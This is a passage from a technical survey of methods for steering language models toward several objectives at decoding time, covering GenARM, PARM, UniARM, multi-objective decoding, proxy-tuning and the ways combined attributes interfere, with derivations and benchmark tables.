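| Llama 2 7B chat, assistant | 44.4 | 82.1 | 0.93 | 1.42 |

On Alpaca-7B, parameter merging reached a hypervolume of 69.8, and multi-objective decoding, which mixes the predictions of fine-tuned models, reached 90.0. GenARM's results also bunched together on the frontier, while PARM's were more evenly spread. When Lin and colleagues gave the capacity of the adapter's shared part to the preference-specific part, PARM's hypervolume fell from 113.4 to 104.4.

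One test prompt asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. With all the weight on helpfulness, the steered model suggested inflating claims and inventing an identity. At equal weights, it advised making only accurate claims with valid documents. With all the weight on harmlessness, it told the user not to do anything illegal.

### UniARM: objectives as sentences

According to *UniARM*, PARM's shared part can pick up features that belong to one objective, and its preference-specific part can miss them. UniARM therefore uses the same features for every objective, and the preferences change only how strongly each feature counts.

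It starts from a short description of each objective. For humour, this is "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The reward model's embedding layer, which turns text into vectors, converts each description into a vector $o_i$. The user's weights then mix these into a single preference vector:

$$o'=\sum_i\alpha_i\,o_i$$

A small low-rank network turns $o'$ into two further vectors, a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\eta$. They adjust the shared features $h'$ one component at a time:

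$$\tilde h=(1+\gamma)\odot h'+\eta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means componentwise multiplication. If a feature has the value 2, a scale of 0.5 and a shift of −1 leave it at 2, while a scale of −0.5 with no shift halves it to 1.

UniARM also adds a second loss to PARM's weighted one. Public reward models score both answers in a pair, and the answer with the higher weighted total becomes the overall winner. Suppose one answer scores 3 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness, and the other scores 1 on both. With weights of 0.5 each, the second answer wins by 1 to 0.5. The overall winner therefore depends on the size of the score differences, which PARM's loss does not use.

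The safety tests use the same design as PARM's. In the assistant test, reward models built on Tulu-2-7B guide Tulu-2-13B. Each cell gives the hypervolume followed by the mean inner product.

| Steered model | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, safety | 97.7 / 1.78 | 109.0 / 2.75 | 129.2 / 3.58 |
| Alpaca-65B, safety | 111.7 / 1.99 | 120.9 / 3.52 | 131.8 / 3.76 |
| Tulu-2-13B, assistant | 97.4 / 1.07 | 119.2 / 1.21 | 125.6 / 1.34 |

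Most of the improvement on Alpaca-7B came from the new adapter, which reached a hypervolume of 123.5 without the second loss. The rest may be partly an artefact, because public reward models also score the test responses. If the same models determined the overall winners, the second loss trains UniARM on scores from the models used to evaluate it.

In one example, the prompt asked how to vandalise a classroom. The table gives the harmlessness scores of the two methods' replies as the weights change.

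| Weight on harmlessness | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −34.5 | −44.3 |
| 0.3 | −32.0 | −34.8 |
| 0.5 | −36.3 | −16.0 |
| 0.6 | −5.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 15.3 | 18.1 |

PARM gives harmful advice up to a weight of 0.5, then produces the same refusal word for word at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. UniARM changes more gradually, although at equal weights its reply still includes some suggestions for vandalism. This comparison uses a single prompt, chosen to illustrate UniARM's advantage.

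### Whether the rankings hold up

GenARM may have been at a disadvantage in these comparisons. Lin and colleagues trained its reward models for one pass through the data and PARM for two. They also used the same $\beta_r$ for both objectives and made the weights add up to 1, instead of using the separate scales from GenARM's own experiments. The mean inner product was also unstable. *UniARM* lists the same training settings for GenARM on Alpaca-7B but reports a value of 1.78 instead of 0.80, which reduces PARM's lead on that measure from 224% to 54%.

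*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* reversed the order in a third comparison, which reran the methods from their official code on 1,000 safety prompts. GenARM's hypervolume was 110.7 to PARM's 102.6 on Alpaca-7B, and 262.2 to 222.0 on Alpaca-65B. Multi-objective decoding, which had trailed both in PARM's own test, beat them on the smaller model with 114.1. The absolute figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because hypervolume depends on the reference point and the settings tested, but the order of the methods should be. The paper mainly tested its own game-based way of combining the rewards, which beat all three, so there was little reason to favour GenARM over PARM.

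The evidence that joint training gives better trade-offs is therefore weaker than PARM's results suggest. Only UniARM's own experiments show it outperforming PARM. The saving from running one reward model instead of several does not depend on these rankings.

### Small models guiding large ones

The token rule needs only the next-token probabilities of the base model and the reward model, so the two can differ greatly in size. They must share a vocabulary because the rule multiplies their probabilities token by token. All the pairs tested here come from the Llama family.

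Xu and colleagues used GenARM with a 7-billion-parameter reward model to steer Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 805 general instructions. They measured how often each steered model's answer beat that of the unsteered 7-billion-parameter model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, GenARM closed more than 70% of the gap between the unsteered model and a version fine-tuned with DPO, without training the large model. When they compared the answers with GPT-4's instead, GenARM closed about half the gap, or just over 60% after they corrected for length. Best-of-16 sampling did better than GenARM on that length-corrected score but lost to it in direct comparisons.

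The safety tests with Alpaca-65B show that a 7-billion-parameter reward model can also shift the balance between two objectives in a frozen model nine times its size. The benefit of using the larger model is less clear. In Lin and colleagues' results, PARM's hypervolume was only 7% higher with the 65B model than with the 7B one, and UniARM's was 2% higher. The graders scored helpfulness and harmlessness, so they may have missed other benefits of a larger model, such as better knowledge. None of these safety tests included a fine-tuned 65B model, so they do not show how much performance is lost by training only the small reward model.

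### Adding an objective later

Adding an objective such as brevity to GenARM requires training only one new model, as with separate value functions. The main effort is finding a suitable scale for that model's reward.

PARM loses much of this freedom because its linear layer takes a fixed number of weights and its shared matrices were trained for the original objectives. Adding brevity means enlarging the layer and retraining on both the old and new preference data. Without the old data, the model may lose some of what it learned. Retraining is a small job compared with fine-tuning the base model. In the common-agency experiments, training one adapter took about 1.6 hours on a single GPU. But a developer who has only downloaded the reward model may not have all the old data.

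UniARM looks more flexible, because its preference vector stays the same size regardless of the number of objectives. A user could write "The response should be brief" and mix its vector with the others without changing the network. But the reward model may not respond sensibly, since it has learned from only two or three descriptions. *UniARM* includes no test on an objective left out of training, and training on brevity with its second loss would require brevity scores for the training pairs.

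Developers could also combine the two designs by using one joint model for the established objectives and a separate reward model for each new one. The token rule allows this, though developers would again have to match the models' scales. A joint model can also supply separate rewards. The common-agency experiments queried PARM with all the weight on one objective at a time, then combined the results using their own method. On Alpaca-7B, this raised the hypervolume from 102.6 to 176.6.

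## Mixing the predictions of several policies: multi-objective decoding

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines several policies, each a language model fine-tuned for one objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. At every token, MOD mixes the policies' predictions according to the user's preference weights, which the user can change at any time without further training. Unlike GenARM, which trains reward models in the form of language models, MOD needs no reward models during generation, because each policy's probabilities already reflect the reward it was fine-tuned for. However, all the policies have to run at every token, and the text comes from a blend of them rather than from a single fixed model that is being steered.

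### Recovering a reward from a policy

If fine-tuning for reward $r_i$ with a KL penalty fully succeeds, the resulting policy $\pi_i$ is the ideal policy for that reward. Rearranging the ideal policy's formula, as before, gives the reward in terms of the policy, with $Z_i(x)$ as the normaliser:

$$r_i(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_i(x)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and fine-tuning raises one response's probability from 1% to 4% but leaves another's at 1%. The first response's reward must then be higher than the second's by 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect this difference.

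The ideal policy for several objectives is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta)$. Substituting the expression for each reward gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_i\left(\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{w_i}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1-\sum_i w_i}\,\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

When the weights add up to 1, the exponent on the base model is zero. The base model cancels, leaving only the weighted product of the policies:

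$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}$$

In practice, the program takes a weighted sum of the policies' next-token log-probabilities. This only approximates the product over whole responses because that product does not split into separate factors for each token, as *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) points out.

Suppose someone asks whether they can repair a toaster themselves. The first two rows of the table give each policy's probabilities for the first token, and the other rows show three ways of combining them.

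| | Yes | Possibly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Harmlessness policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| MOD, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| MOD, weights 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

At equal weights, MOD takes the square root of 0.7 × 0.1 for "Yes", which is 0.265, and gets 0.245 for each of the other tokens. Dividing by their total, 0.754, gives the probabilities in the table. A plain average can give a token a high probability because of one policy alone. The product favours tokens that are reasonably likely under both policies, so "Possibly" rises from 0.25 with the plain average to 0.32.

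The derivation assumes that all the policies started from the same base model and used the same $\beta$. If the harmlessness policy had been tuned with half the KL penalty, its log-probabilities would have moved twice as far from the base model's, and equal weights would give harmlessness twice the intended influence.

If the weights don't add up to 1, the program has to run the base model too. With weights of 1 and 1, for example, the objective is the full sum of both rewards, and the program must divide the product of the two policies' probabilities by the base model's probabilities. With a single policy and a weight of 0.5, the formula gives the model that fine-tuning would have produced with twice the KL penalty. A negative weight reverses an objective.

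Shi and colleagues search for a single response rather than sampling from the mixture. Among responses whose weighted reward reaches some threshold, they look for the one with the highest probability under the base model. They prove that the response with the highest weighted product solves this problem for some threshold, then approximate that response with greedy search, taking the highest-scoring token at each step. Greedy search produces no sampling distribution, so they could not measure the KL divergence from the base model. They offer sample texts as evidence that MOD does not deviate far from the base model.

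### Penalties other than KL divergence

The same approach works with a wider family of penalties, called f-divergences. An f-divergence takes the ratio $u=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for each response, applies a function $f(u)$, and averages the result over the base model's responses. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the usual KL divergence. For a suitable $f$ with slope $f'$, the ideal policy is

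$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,(f')^{-1}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,f'\Big(\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)-Z(x)\Big)$$

The formula converts each policy into a reward, adds the weighted rewards and converts the total back into a policy. With the usual KL divergence, $f'$ is a logarithm plus a constant, which gives the weighted product again. Forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions, uses $f(u)=-\log u$. Shi and colleagues drop the normaliser $Z(x)$ to make decoding practical, and the result is a weighted harmonic mean, $1/\sum_i(w_i/\pi_i)$. In the toaster example, the probabilities at equal weights would be 0.30, 0.41 and 0.29. "Possibly" becomes the most likely token because a low probability from either policy reduces a harmonic mean more than it reduces a weighted product.

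Some penalties don't work, because they let fine-tuning reduce a response's probability to zero, which erases the information about its reward. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four possible responses and no penalty. The first response scores 1 on one objective and −1 on the other, and the second has the opposite scores. One of the remaining two scores 0.5 on both objectives, and the other scores 0 on both. Each policy puts all its probability on the response that scores 1 on its objective. The best compromise at equal weights is the response that scores 0.5 on both, but it can't be identified from the policies because they give both remaining responses zero probability. A KL penalty avoids this problem by leaving every response with some probability, which the chi-squared and total variation penalties don't guarantee.

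### When the policies are imperfect

Real fine-tuning never reaches the ideal policy exactly. Shi and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;2\,e^{C}L$$

The loss is the shortfall in the objective (weighted reward minus the KL penalty), measured in units of $\beta$. $L$ is the largest difference, over all policies and responses, between the log-probability a policy gives a response and the one given by the ideal policy for its reward. $C$ is an upper limit on the KL divergence from the base model to each policy, actual or ideal. With $C=1$ and $L=0.1$, the loss is at most 0.54. With $C=5$ and the same $L$, the limit on the loss rises to about 30, which is too loose to be of much use.

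The factor $e^C$ appears because the proof divides by the sum of the weighted product over all responses, which can be tiny when the policies favour different responses. A simpler argument gives a bound that doesn't depend on $C$. If every log-probability is within $L$ of the ideal, the weighted sum of logarithms is also within $L$, and so is the logarithm of the normaliser. The mixture's log-probabilities are therefore off by at most $2L$, which limits the loss to $2L$.

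Even this tighter limit is not very informative for ordinary text, because $L$ covers the worst case among all possible responses and errors add up over tokens. An error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, makes $L$ equal to 3 after 300 tokens. Measuring $L$ also requires knowing the ideal policies. Neither limit covers the extra error from choosing one token at a time.

Shi and colleagues tuned three policies built from Mistral-7B for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and deliberately stopped the training early. Using 200 prompts, they mixed the policies equally and averaged the scores on five attributes.

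| Penalty during fine-tuning | Best single policy | MOD |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 58.95 | 59.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 58.48 | 59.41 |
| 0.3-divergence | 57.19 | 56.02 |
| 0.5-divergence | 56.85 | 56.39 |

Even though the policies were imperfect, the mixture was slightly better than the best single policy with the first two penalties and only slightly worse with the others.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tested the product rule more directly. They trained small Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning on one reward each, combined their predictions, and compared the combination with a model trained jointly on the combined reward. On maths problems, with rewards for correctness and length, the combination's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the jointly trained model's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The best single-reward model was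 off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

The combination can earn a high reward without writing like the trained model. When the policies were trained with online reinforcement learning, the combination was closer to the trained model than the base model was for all 32 combined rewards tested. When they were trained on fixed preference pairs using DPO, it was closer in only 13 of 32 cases, even though it earned a similar reward.

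Some combinations also steered too weakly. Certain training methods discard the scale of the reward, so a model trained on an average of several rewards moves about as far from the base model as one trained on a single reward. An average of separate policies moves a shorter distance because their changes partly cancel. If two policies change the log-probabilities by the same amount in unrelated directions, their equal-weight average moves 71% as far as each one does, and with 16 such policies it moves 25% as far. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore scaled up the combined change to match the typical distance of a single policy. On the affected rewards, the combination then achieved 83% to 100% of the gain from training a model on the averaged reward. With this scaling, the weights no longer add up to 1, so the base model has to run as well.

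They also tried to approximate rewards that none of the policies had been trained on. They scored a small sample of responses with the new reward, then used regression to find the weights that best reproduced those scores from the policies' changes in log-probability. A second check, on responses left out of the regression, estimated whether the approximation would work. An approximation failed if it neither achieved half of the reward gain nor came closer to the trained model than the base model was. Of the 23 approximations that passed the check, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 that did not pass. Existing policies can therefore sometimes approximate a missing one, although most of these tests used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

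### Combining three Tülu models

Shi and colleagues also mixed three existing models from the Tülu 2 family. CodeTülu has 7 billion parameters and specialises in programming. The other two have 13 billion parameters each. Tülu-HH was trained on Anthropic's preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, and Tülu-Ultra was trained on ratings of general answer quality. The table lists the weights in the order CodeTülu, Tülu-HH, Tülu-Ultra.

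| Model or weights | Coding | Maths | Reasoning | Toxic text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTülu | 41.68 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
| Tülu-HH | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| Tülu-Ultra | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 35.37 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.12 | 44 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

With three quarters of the weight on CodeTülu, the mixture beat CodeTülu alone on all four measures, including coding. But it scored lower than Tülu-Ultra in maths and produced slightly more toxic text than Tülu-HH.

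At equal weights, the mixture had the best reasoning score and almost no toxic text, but its coding score fell to 21.95, lower than that of any of its models. One likely reason is that a single wrong token can make a program fail, so a compromise between two ways of writing it may not work. In a test with only CodeTülu and Tülu-HH, equal weights gave a coding score of 36.59, between the two models' scores.

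These results also go beyond what the derivation covers, because models with 7 and 13 billion parameters cannot have started from the same base model, and CodeTülu learned by imitating examples rather than from a reward. Shi and colleagues treat imitation as if it optimised some unknown reward. When the base models differ, the weighted product amounts to steering a blend of them, and the blend changes with the weights. Giving CodeTülu more weight therefore changes the underlying language model as well as the emphasis on programming. Shi and colleagues tried only three settings of the weights and did not select them carefully, so better mixtures may exist.

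### Logit combinations that can keep one model frozen

Several related methods also add and subtract logits, but some of them do keep a single frozen model.

| Method | What it combines | Does it steer a single frozen model? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective decoding | One fine-tuned policy per objective | No |
| Language model arithmetic | Models, prompts and classifiers | Yes, if the formula contains only one language model |
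| Differences between small models | A large model and the effect of tuning a small one | Yes, with small tuned models running alongside |
| Contrastive prompts | One model with different prompts | Yes |

#### Language model arithmetic

Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, put models, prompts and classifiers into one formula. Each ingredient $Q_i$ is a next-token distribution with a strength $\lambda_i$, and the steered distribution is

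$$P(y_t)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\log Q_i(y_t)}{\sum_i\lambda_i}\Big)$$

This is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to the ingredients $Q_i$. If each $Q_i is a fine-tuned policy and the strengths add up to 1, the formula is the same as MOD's. The ingredients can also come from one frozen model with different instructions. If $M$ is the model without instructions and $M_{\text{formal}}$ is the same model told to be formal, $2M_{\text{formal}}-M$ produces more formal text than $M_{\text{formal}}$ alone. A classifier $C$ adds its log-probability to the sum, so FUDGE is $M+C$.

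A weighted sum has trouble promoting a token to which one ingredient gives a very low probability. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore add a union operator, which gives each token the higher of its two probabilities and then rescales. In the toaster example, this gives 0.44 for "Yes", 0.19 for "Possibly" and 0.38 for "No". The intersection operator uses the lower probability instead and gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Union suits a user who wants traits from both ingredients somewhere in the text, while intersection favours tokens that fit both.

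Union also helps remove an attribute. The formula $M-0.96\,\text{union}(M_{\text{toxic}},M)$ penalises only the tokens that an instruction to be toxic makes more likely, and keeps the other tokens in their original proportions. The penalty is steep because the strengths add up to 0.04. A token that is 10% more likely with the toxic instruction has its probability divided by about 10 before rescaling.

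Dekoninck and colleagues tested this by having Llama 2 13B reply to 2,000 toxic messages from the website 4chan.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.288 | 13.46 |
| FUDGE | 0.234 | 14.71 |
| Subtracting the toxic prompt | 0.208 | 12.73 |
| Subtracting the union | 0.201 | 11.08 |
| Subtracting the union, plus a classifier | 0.172 | 11.40 |

Combining a prompt with a classifier worked best. Judging on both toxicity and relevance, GPT-4 rated this version's replies better than those from plain subtraction in 43% of comparisons and worse in 35%, with the rest tied. Without the classifier, the figures were 40% and 38%.

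In another test, Dekoninck and colleagues combined several attributes, such as happiness, simplicity and formality, and varied the strength of one at a time over 1,000 writing tasks. Most attributes increased roughly in line with their share of the total strength, but the results don't show how much the other attributes decreased. Perplexity peaked at 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst of the separately prompted models. Each prompt in a formula requires another pass through the model, so they use speculative sampling to reduce the computation.

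#### Differences between small models

A small model can also show a large one what fine-tuning would change. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune a small model and add the resulting change in its logits to those of a large, frozen model:

$$\text{logits}=s_{\text{large}}+\big(s_{\text{small, tuned}}-s_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)$$

If tuning doubled a token's probability in the small model, proxy-tuning doubles it in the large one, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. According to the theory behind MOD, this can work because the difference between the small model's log-probabilities before and after tuning represents the reward it learned. Adding that difference to the large model's log-probabilities steers the large model toward the same reward.

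With 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models as the small pair, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the average gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter model and its fine-tuned chat version, but results varied widely by task. Toxic output fell from 67.4% to zero, matching the chat version, and scores for truthful and informative answers were higher than the chat version's. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 9.6% to only 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the chat version. On programming tasks, the steered large models usually did no better than the small tuned model alone.

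These tests used one tuned model at a time. Shi and colleagues extend the formula to several objectives by fine-tuning a small model for each and adding the weighted changes to the large model's logits:

$$\log\pi(y_t)=\log\pi_{\text{large}}(y_t)+\sum_i w_i\log\frac{\pi_{\text{small},i}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y_t)}+\text{constant}$$

This would keep the large model frozen while the user changes the balance, much as GenARM does. Shi and colleagues give the formula but report no experiments with it.

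Like GenARM, proxy-tuning normally requires a shared vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this requirement by combining predictions for bytes instead of tokens. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models consistently gave better results than either the large model or the small tuned one.

#### Contrastive prompts

Another option is to train no language models. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) present MCA, a method that uses two prompts for each objective. The expert prompt encourages responses with a high reward, and the adversarial prompt encourages responses with a low one.

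1. The frozen model writes several responses to a question, and a reward model scores them.
2. The frozen model sees the best responses as examples and writes more like them, then does the same with the worst. This repeats until the best and worst scores stop changing or the method reaches a set limit.
3. A commercial language model, such as GPT-4, reads the best and worst responses to a few questions and writes instructions that would encourage each kind.

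During generation, the frozen model predicts the next token with every prompt. MCA scores each token by how much more likely it is with the expert prompt, $z_i^+$, than with the adversarial one, $z_i^-$:

$$\text{score}(y_t)=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,z_i^+,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,z_i^-,y_{<t})}$$

The program excludes tokens that are very unlikely with the expert prompt, since a ratio can be high even when both probabilities are tiny. It then rescales the remaining tokens' scores into probabilities.

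MCA adds the ratios themselves, whereas MOD and proxy-tuning add their logarithms. When objectives conflict, adding the ratios lets a token's high ratio for one objective outweigh a proportionally low ratio for another. Suppose the helpfulness prompts give one token a ratio of 4 and the harmlessness prompts give it 0.25, while another token gets 1.5 from both. At equal weights, MCA scores the first token 2.125 and the second 1.5, so the first wins. If MCA added logarithms, the first would score 0 and the second 0.41, so the second would win.

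In tests with Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, changing the weights produced a range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas the unsteered model gave a single result. Replacing the constructed prompts with a simple request for "helpful" answers, for example, gave worse trade-offs, as did leaving out the adversarial prompts. The gains were uneven even for single objectives. On one dataset, MCA raised the untuned Llama model's helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.79, but its harmlessness stayed almost the same, at −0.56 compared with −0.55. A prompt can only draw out behaviour that the frozen model already has, whereas fine-tuning a policy for each objective can teach new behaviour.

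## Why combined attributes interfere and fluency suffers

Suppose a user wants a reply that is both polite and brief, and the base model is equally likely to begin with token A or token B. After A, half of the endings are polite but long, and the other half are brief but rude. After B, half are both polite and brief, and the other half are neither. A politeness predictor and a brevity predictor would each give both tokens a 50% chance of leading to their attribute. Any rule that combines only these two predictions must score A and B equally, although only B can lead to a reply with both attributes.

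### What separate predictors miss

The ideal steered model multiplies each token's probability by the average exponentiated reward of the endings that could follow it. With several objectives, this factor is

$$F(y_t)=\mathbb{E}_{y_{>t}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big)\,\Big|\,x,\,y_{\le t}\Big]$$

Suppose each attribute's reward is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the two weights and $\beta$ all equal 1. Every ending after A has exactly one of the attributes, so A's factor is $e^1$, or about 2.72. After B, the total reward is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so B's factor is $(e^2+e^0)/2$, or about 4.19. The table compares this exact rule with two ways of combining separate predictions.

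| Rule | Factor for A | Factor for B | Steered probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.72 | 4.19 | 61% |
| Multiply a separate factor for each attribute | 3.46 | 3.46 | 50% |
| Add expected rewards, then exponentiate | 2.72 | 2.72 | 50% |

Multiplying separate factors fails because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. With $X_i=\exp(w_i r_i/\beta)$ and two attributes,

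$$\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2]=\mathbb{E}[X_1]\,\mathbb{E}[X_2]+\text{Cov}(X_1,X_2)$$

The covariance is positive when the attributes tend to occur in the same endings and negative when they tend to exclude each other. In the example it is 0.74 after B and −0.74 after A. Neither predictor provides information about the covariance, because each was trained on a single attribute.

Adding expected rewards, as controlled decoding does, gives 50% for a different reason. This rule is correct if the controller steers only one token and the base model writes the rest, because both tokens then lead to an average reward of 1. But a controller that keeps steering well after B would reach endings that are both polite and brief 88% of the time, raising B's average reward to 1.76, while A's would stay at 1.

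The error grows as steering gets stronger. At $\beta=0.5$, the exact rule gives B 79%, while both shortcuts still give it 50%. If the user accepts only replies with both attributes, B's correct share is 100%. A single predictor trained on the combined, exponentiated reward could capture the connection between the attributes, but it would need retraining for each new set of weights.

### A physicist who is also an author

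The same problem appears in real text. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suit both. They generated 200 completions by multiplying the two sets of next-token probabilities and rescaling at every step.

They then scored each completion in two ways. The token-level score multiplies the rescaled probabilities from each step, and the whole-text score multiplies the probabilities that the two prompts give to the complete text. They also measured how probable each completion was after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation with this probability was 0.958 for the whole-text scores and 0.090 for the token-level scores, the latter not significantly different from zero. Compared with the whole-text scores,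 the token-level scores favoured "a great guy" and undervalued "Carl Sagan".

Rescaling hides disagreement between the prompts. Suppose that after "James", the author prompt gives "Baldwin" 90% and "Clerk" 1%, while the physicist prompt gives "Clerk" 90% and "Baldwin" 1%, because of James Clerk Maxwell. Multiplying the two prompts' probabilities gives 0.009 for each token. If we ignore all other tokens, rescaling these products to sum to 100% raises each to 50%, which removes the evidence that "James" was a poor start. A generic opening such as "a" gets a high combined probability because it is common after both prompts.

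In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) describe the same distortion when scores represent rules, such as the grammar of a programming language. They note that token-by-token decoding is exact if the score of each unfinished text equals the average score of its possible endings, which is the factor $F$ above.

Chan and colleagues' example uses only one old model and one pair of prompts. But it isolates the effect of working token by token, because it uses no trained classifiers, which could add their own errors.

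### Three attributes in 1,400 texts

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, tested the older methods with three attributes at once. Each text had to have a given sentiment (positive or negative), a given topic (world news, sports, business or science and technology) and no toxic language, which makes eight combinations. For each combination, every method generated five continuations of each of 35 opening phrases from the PPLM experiments, for a total of 1,400 texts per method. The researchers used separate classifiers to score the three attributes and GPT-2 Large to measure perplexity.

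| Method | Average relevance | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 71.0% | 64.7% | 63.5% | 84.9% | 62.6 |
| GeDi | 81.4% | 76.1% | 73.8% | 94.2% | 116.6 |
| MUCOCO | 73.9% | 65.0% | 67.2% | 89.5% | 405.6 |
| Mix and Match | 79.7% | 73.5% | 69.9% | 95.8% | 63.0 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 81.3% | 74.4% | 76.9% | 92.7% | 31.9 |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 87.4% | 86.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 28.4 |

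MUCOCO treats the attributes as constraints and optimises the whole text at once. Contrastive prefixes are trained vectors placed before the text. They steer a fixed model much as a prompt does.

The average relevance makes every method look better than it was, because toxicity was easy to avoid when the opening phrases were not chosen to provoke it. The average also doesn't measure how often a single text had all three attributes. If each score is read as the share of texts with that attribute, then anywhere from 44% to 74% of GeDi's texts could have had all three, and anywhere from 13% to 64% of PPLM's.

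Some combinations were much harder than others. GeDi scored 75.7% on the business topic both when it controlled only the topic and when it added negative sentiment. With positive sentiment, its score fell to 54.3%. For contrastive prefixes, the score fell from 93.5% to 41.7%. Gu and colleagues point out that news about business and world affairs is often bad, so there are few positive examples.

*Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) compared controlling one attribute at a time with controlling all three together, using the same opening phrases and classifiers for both. Each cell below gives the single-attribute figure first and the combined figure second. PriorControl is the study's own method.

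| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 80.0% → 64.7% | 70.6% → 63.5% | 63.2 → 62.6 |
| GeDi | 82.3% → 76.1% | 83.2% → 73.8% | 81.6 → 116.6 |
| MUCOCO | 75.4% → 65.0% | 73.5% → 67.2% | 381.7 → 405.6 |
| Mix and Match | 82.8% → 73.5% | 75.6% → 69.9% | 65.2 → 63.0 |
| PriorControl | 97.1% → 88.0% | 95.9% → 87.4% | 54.3 → 34.7 |

Every method lost some control over both sentiment and topic, but perplexity rose only for GeDi and MUCOCO. Interference can therefore weaken attribute control, reduce fluency, or both. With GeDi, several classifier terms together can promote a token that has low probability under the base model. PPLM can rescale its combined gradient to a fixed length, in which case extra attributes share a fixed-size update instead of making it larger. That may be why PPLM's perplexity stayed level while its control of sentiment fell by 15 points.

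### Averages that miss the overlap

Gu and colleagues explain the interference geometrically, treating each sentence as a point in space, with similar sentences close together. A controller trained on one attribute learns roughly where that attribute's sentences are centred. Combining two controllers amounts to aiming for a point between the two centres, but sentences with both attributes may lie elsewhere.

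For example, most positive sentences in the training data praise films, and most sports sentences are neutral match reports. There may be few useful sentences halfway between these two groups. A delighted account of a home win belongs to both groups but is at the edge of each.

Their remedy is to search for the overlap directly:

1. An encoder turns labelled training sentences into points. Its training separates attributes of the same kind, such as positive and negative, and pulls the three datasets closer together, so that differences in source matter less.
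2. The search begins at points that lie close to sentences with each wanted attribute.
3. For each attribute, it finds the $K$ nearest sentences and averages their positions. It then moves to the weighted average of these results and repeats the step.
4. A small network converts the final point into a prefix that steers the fixed language model.

Varying $K$ directly tests the explanation. Average relevance was 87.4% with $K=200$, but 75.5% with $K=5{,}000$, where the search uses such large groups of sentences that it reduces to averaging the centres. Very small values made the results erratic because single unusual sentences had too much influence.

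The search raised topic relevance to 91.7% for positive business texts. It finds rare combinations in the training sentences, so it cannot help much when the data contain none. It also needs a trained encoder and prefix network, whereas GeDi and FUDGE need only their attribute models.

This explanation fits methods that average vectors better than it fits GeDi, because multiplying two exact distributions over whole texts would automatically favour texts that are likely under both. GeDi's losses are more likely to come from imperfect classifiers and from multiplying token by token.

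PriorControl finds the overlap differently, by learning a reversible transformation that turns each attribute's irregular cloud of points into a simple bell-shaped one. Points between the centres of two transformed clouds are much more likely to lie in their overlap. Average relevance reached 89.9%, and a further optimisation step raised it to 92.2%.

### When one request contains another

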